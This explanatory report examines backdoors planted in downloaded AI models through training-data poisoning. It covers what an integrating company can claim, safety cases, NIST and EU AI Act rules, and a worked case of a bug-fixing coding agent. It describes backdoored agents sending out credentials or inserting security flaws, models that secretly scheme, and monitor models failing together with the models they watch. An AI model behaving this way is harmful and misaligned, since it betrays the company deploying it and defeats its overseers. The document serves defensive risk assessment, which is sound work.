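An attacker can avoid the first problem by getting poisoned text into the training data of a model that people already want. A 2025 experiment found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* reports that these documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model tested. Researchers had previously assumed that the poison had to make up a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean millions of documents. The planted behaviours included producing gibberish, switching language and complying with harmful requests.

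The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading open models, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for those. Even when 250 documents are enough to teach a model a backdoor, the backdoor may not survive later training. The attacker also has to get the documents past any filtering the developer uses.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training on clean data. Zhang pretrained three Qwen3 models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. The attack succeeded more often in larger models and still sometimes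 worked when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens and 0.0005% is 5 million. The supplier in this scenario is honest and may never learn that its model has a backdoor.

### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

Suppose attackers have planted *n* backdoors in models that companies now use, and each has a probability *d* of becoming public. If the discoveries are independent,

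probability of no reports = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If there were 20 backdoors and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability of seeing no reports would be about one in a million. If each had a 2% chance, it would be 67%. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against backdoors that people would easily notice, such as those that often disrupt ordinary use, but poor evidence against backdoors that respond only to a secret trigger, because ordinary validation almost never includes the trigger.

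A company that suffers an attack might not trace it to the checkpoint. If a coding agent sends a credentials file to a stranger, investigators may blame a malicious instruction in something the agent had read, or an ordinary error. The company may also keep the attack quiet. Banerjee, who writes about AI sabotage for the policy newsletter The Substrate, points out that victims don't like to publicise a breach and attackers have no reason to.

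A survey of weights comparable to the Malspark scan would be hard to interpret. At DECREE's false alarm rate, it would flag about 59,000 clean repositories, and someone would have to investigate each one. Even finding a real trigger might not explain why it changes the model's behaviour. CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1's weights, a list of the words that changed its behaviour and tens of thousands of its answers, but still could not establish why the code got worse.

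## What can an integrator claim about a model it did not train?

An integrator can usually claim that its product works on ordinary inputs, and sometimes that a backdoor could not cause a particular harm. It can't claim that a large downloaded model has no backdoor. At most, it can say that a scan makes a specific type of backdoor unlikely.

The wording of an integrator's claim matters when someone has to approve the product. In aviation and nuclear engineering, the approver often relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their risk management, but adoption is limited and experts disagree about whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

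### The gap between two sets of tests

Suppose a supplier tests a language model on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and publishes good scores. An integrator fine-tunes the model to fix bugs in its own software, tests it on 1,000 old bugs, and also gets good results. Both sets of results can be accurate and still leave half of this table empty:

| | Ordinary inputs | Inputs with the trigger |
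|---|---|---|
| Model as released | Supplier's general tests | No tests |
| Model after fine-tuning | Integrator's task tests | No tests |

An attacker would use the trigger on the integrator's fine-tuned model. An honest supplier can't test this case because it doesn't know the trigger or have the integrator's model, and a dishonest one wouldn't publish the result. Other tests are poor substitutes, because ordinary inputs don't set off the backdoor, and results from the supplier's original model may not hold after fine-tuning, which can change the backdoor. An approver can easily miss this gap because the supplier's report covers "the model" and the integrator's covers "the product".

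*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how changes to an AI system can invalidate earlier safety evidence. Engineers traditionally certify a system and then freeze it, but developers keep fine-tuning AI systems, combining models and adding tools. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can also change it without the integrator's involvement. With a downloaded checkpoint, the integrator can keep using the same file.

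### Four claims

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it | Can an integrator obtain the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product performs its task on ordinary inputs | Tests of the deployed version on inputs like those it will receive | Different inputs in real use, or a later change to the model | Yes |
| The model has no backdoor of a named type | A scan of the deployed version, with known error rates for that type on similar models | A backdoor designed to evade the scanner, or one that later training activates | In part, because a scan can miss some |
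| The model has no backdoor | A proof covering every possible trigger, or a trustworthy record of all the data and training, from every party that changed the weights | One working trigger, or one step that nobody can vouch for | No, for a large downloaded model |
| A backdoor could not cause a given harm | A barrier outside the model that works whatever the model outputs, and tests of that barrier | A way around the barrier, or a new permission | Often, if the harm is specific and the integrator controls every route to it |

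A claim about a named type of backdoor has to be narrow to be useful. For example, an integrator could write, "We searched the deployed encoder for small patches that give unrelated images the same feature vector, using a scanner that caught 99% of such backdoors in tests." From this, unlike from "We scanned the encoder and found nothing," the approver can see what the scan could have missed, including faint patterns that cover the whole image.

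The last claim is the only one the integrator can test without knowing the trigger. The integrator can replace the model with a simple program that always produces the harmful output, such as a command to send a file to an outsider, and check whether the barrier stops it. This simulates a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%.

### What NIST's taxonomy covers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST, warns that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights the way they can often audit open-source software. It also warns that backdoors in third-party models can survive both fine-tuning and safety training, and calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

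The taxonomy suggests using cryptographic methods to verify where data and models came from. It also recommends treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications so that harmful output does less damage. By design, it does not cover how an organisation should decide whether to use a model, given the attacks and the imperfect defences. An approver can use it as a list of what could go wrong, but it contains no test that a model has to pass.

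NIST overstates the research in one place, where it describes the backdoors designed by Goldwasser and colleagues as undetectable in the information-theoretic sense. That would mean even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect them, but the proofs cover only efficient testers.

The March 2025 edition is final, and NIST has since noted only small corrections. It is now developing security controls based partly on the taxonomy. In October 2026 it renamed this project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". A draft outline for systems that classify or predict (NIST, 2026) lists possible controls, including checks on a component's origin and authenticity, filters on outputs, fail-safe procedures, and *least privilege*, which means giving software only the access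 it needs. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

### What EU law requires suppliers to disclose

The EU AI Act requires the supplier of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties (European Commission, *Article 53*). The minimum list (European Commission, *Annex XII*) includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, and the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation. It doesn't include test results, checks for backdoors, or the names of everyone who changed the weights.

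Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to document its evaluation results and show them to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but it gives integrators no explicit right to see them.

Suppliers of many downloadable models are exempt even from these duties. A supplier that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide either set of documents, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The supplier must still publish a summary of the model's training content.

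High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have stricter rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, the company responsible for such a system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. The article exempts openly licensed components but not openly licensed general-purpose models. This requirement seems hard to apply when an integrator downloads a file from a supplier it has never contacted.

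A July 2026 amendment lists what a company can expect from the original provider when it turns that provider's AI system into a high-risk one: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it has clearly ruled out such a change. Even a cooperative provider can report only the failures it knows about.

Another provision, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against attacks on their pretrained components. This makes the integrator responsible for a problem it may lack the information to assess.

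Suppliers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the new dates cover the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter, which include Article 25.

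The think tank CERRE adds in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles defined in the Act. A model that several volunteers have merged, retrained and compressed is one example.

### A worked case: the bug-fixing agent

Suppose a company downloads an open coding model from a republisher, fine-tunes it on its own code and stores it at 4-bit precision. It uses the model as an agent that reads files, runs commands and proposes changes to the company's software. Some of the files come from outside libraries, so strangers can write text that the agent reads.

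A *hazard entry* records how a harm could happen and what would prevent it. The company needs at least two, because a backdoor could steal its credentials or damage its product:

| | Stolen credentials | Flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agent sends passwords or access keys to an outsider | The agent adds a security flaw to the company's software |
| Possible cause | Backdoor from the developer, a republisher or poisoned training data | The same |
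| How the trigger arrives | A comment in an outside library, for example | The same |
| Assumed attack success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Main safeguard | No credentials where the agent runs, and no connection to outside addresses | Someone other than the agent approves every change |
| What could get past it | A password left in a file, combined with an open connection | Any flaw the reviewer misses |

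The assumed rate is deliberately pessimistic. The company can't measure the real rate without the trigger, so its argument shouldn't depend on that rate being low.

### Questions for the supplier

The company should ask the republisher, and the original developer if it can reach them:

- Which model did you start from, and what is the hash of that exact file?
- Who has changed the weights since then, and how?
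- What data did you train on, and who could have added to it?
- Which backdoor scans did you run, on which version, and how often do they miss backdoors or raise false alarms?
- Will you tell us if you replace the file or learn of a problem?

A supplier can lie, so the most useful answers are those the company can check. If the republisher names the parent model, the company can download the original and quantize it itself, which removes the republisher from the supply chain. A matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor introduced during the developer's training.

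Ideally, the supplier would also provide a safety case for the model, which the company could build into its own safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from these, but that developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide them.

### Tests to repeat after a change

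| Change | What the company should repeat |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint from the supplier | Hash check, questions to the supplier, task tests and backdoor scans |
| Fine-tuning or merging | Task tests, backdoor scans, and tests with any trigger found earlier |
| Quantization or pruning | The same tests, in the exact format it will deploy |
| New chat template or system prompt | A reading of the full text, and task tests |
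| New tool, permission or network connection | Tests of the safeguards with a program that imitates a hostile agent |

The company doesn't need to gather all its evidence again each time the model changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes dividing a safety argument into explicit contracts between components, so that replacing a model would require new evidence only for the contracts it affects. Here, fine-tuning invalidates the task tests and scans but not the evidence that the agent has no outside connection, because that evidence depends on the network settings, not the weights.

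### How permissions and checks limit the harm

If the agent's environment contains no credentials, the agent can't steal any from it, whatever triggers the backdoor. But the agent could write code that does nothing in its restricted environment, then reads credentials once the company approves it and runs it on another machine. The safeguard therefore has to cover every place where the agent's code will run, or the argument again depends on reviewers catching the malicious code.

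Review is a weaker safeguard because it catches only some flaws. Suppose an attacker gets the trigger into *N* tasks, the backdoor works with probability *a*, and the reviewer misses a planted flaw with probability *m*. If the attempts are independent,

probability that at least one flaw gets through = 1 − (1 − *a* × *m*)ᴺ

If a backdoor is triggered in 20 tasks and produces a flaw every time, a reviewer who misses 10% of flaws has an 88% chance of missing at least one. Reducing the miss rate to 1% lowers that chance to 18%. A reviewer who seems reliable can therefore be inadequate against an attacker who can try repeatedly. A barrier that blocks every route reduces the miss rate to zero, so no flaw gets through regardless of the number of attempts.

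The check also has to be independent of the agent. If the company used the same downloaded model to review the agent's work, a trigger in the code under review could affect both the agent and the reviewer. NIST warns that models used as monitors are open to attack and may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. A fixed rule, such as a list of permitted network addresses, doesn't have this weakness. For important changes, the company could combine a human reviewer with conventional software that searches for known kinds of flaws.

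None of these safeguards reveals whether the model has a backdoor. If the network log shows no blocked connections, the model may be clean, or the trigger may never have appeared in its input. A blocked attempt to send out a file would justify an investigation, but the cause could be a backdoor, an ordinary mistake, or a malicious instruction in a file. The safeguards work against all three, so they are worth having even if the company thinks a backdoor is unlikely.

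### A trial with a fictional robot maker

Barrett and colleagues tried to build a safety case for a similar decision, in which an imaginary company that makes robots for shared workplaces wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Their work concerned *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, so it applies only partly to backdoors.

The team hoped to build on a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was incapable of scheming, but they found objections they couldn't resolve. They made progress by restricting the agent to product development and by adding controls to the software process and the robots' surroundings. They also changed the company's decision from whether to approve deployment to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. Even then, they lacked evidence that the new controls would work.

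Barrett and colleagues compared their safety case about scheming with official guidance on human insiders and found that they hadn't considered an AI system helping another malicious actor reach the company's systems or data. A backdoor could provide that help, so a safety case about scheming can't simply substitute for one about inherited backdoors.

### Trusting the source or limiting the consequences

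One view is that the argument has to rest on the supplier. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that testing a product cannot by itself justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. The developer also needs evidence about its process and organisation, including control over model versions, competent safety staff and a record of learning from incidents. For a pretrained model, the supplier holds most of that evidence. This view is strongest for harms such as flawed code, where the dangerous output is the product itself and no permission setting can block it.

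The opposing view is that an integrator can't verify enough about the supplier, so it should assume the model may be hostile. MITRE, a US non-profit that advises the government, writes in its *SAFE-AI Full Report* that most organisations will acquire large language models with "little or no method of determining the risks" of running them. An honest supplier can also unknowingly pass on a backdoor if someone poisoned its training data. But strict limits make an agent less useful. An agent that can't install software or look anything up online will fix fewer bugs, and the company will be tempted to relax the limits.

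The better choice depends on the harm. To prevent credential theft, the bug-fixing company should rely mainly on limiting the agent's permissions, since it can test those limits itself and no assurance from the supplier would be as strong. To prevent flawed code, it has to rely more on where the model came from, with code review as a second safeguard. If it can neither trust the source nor adequately limit a serious harm, it has no sound argument for deploying the agent in that role, however well the agent fixes ordinary bugs.
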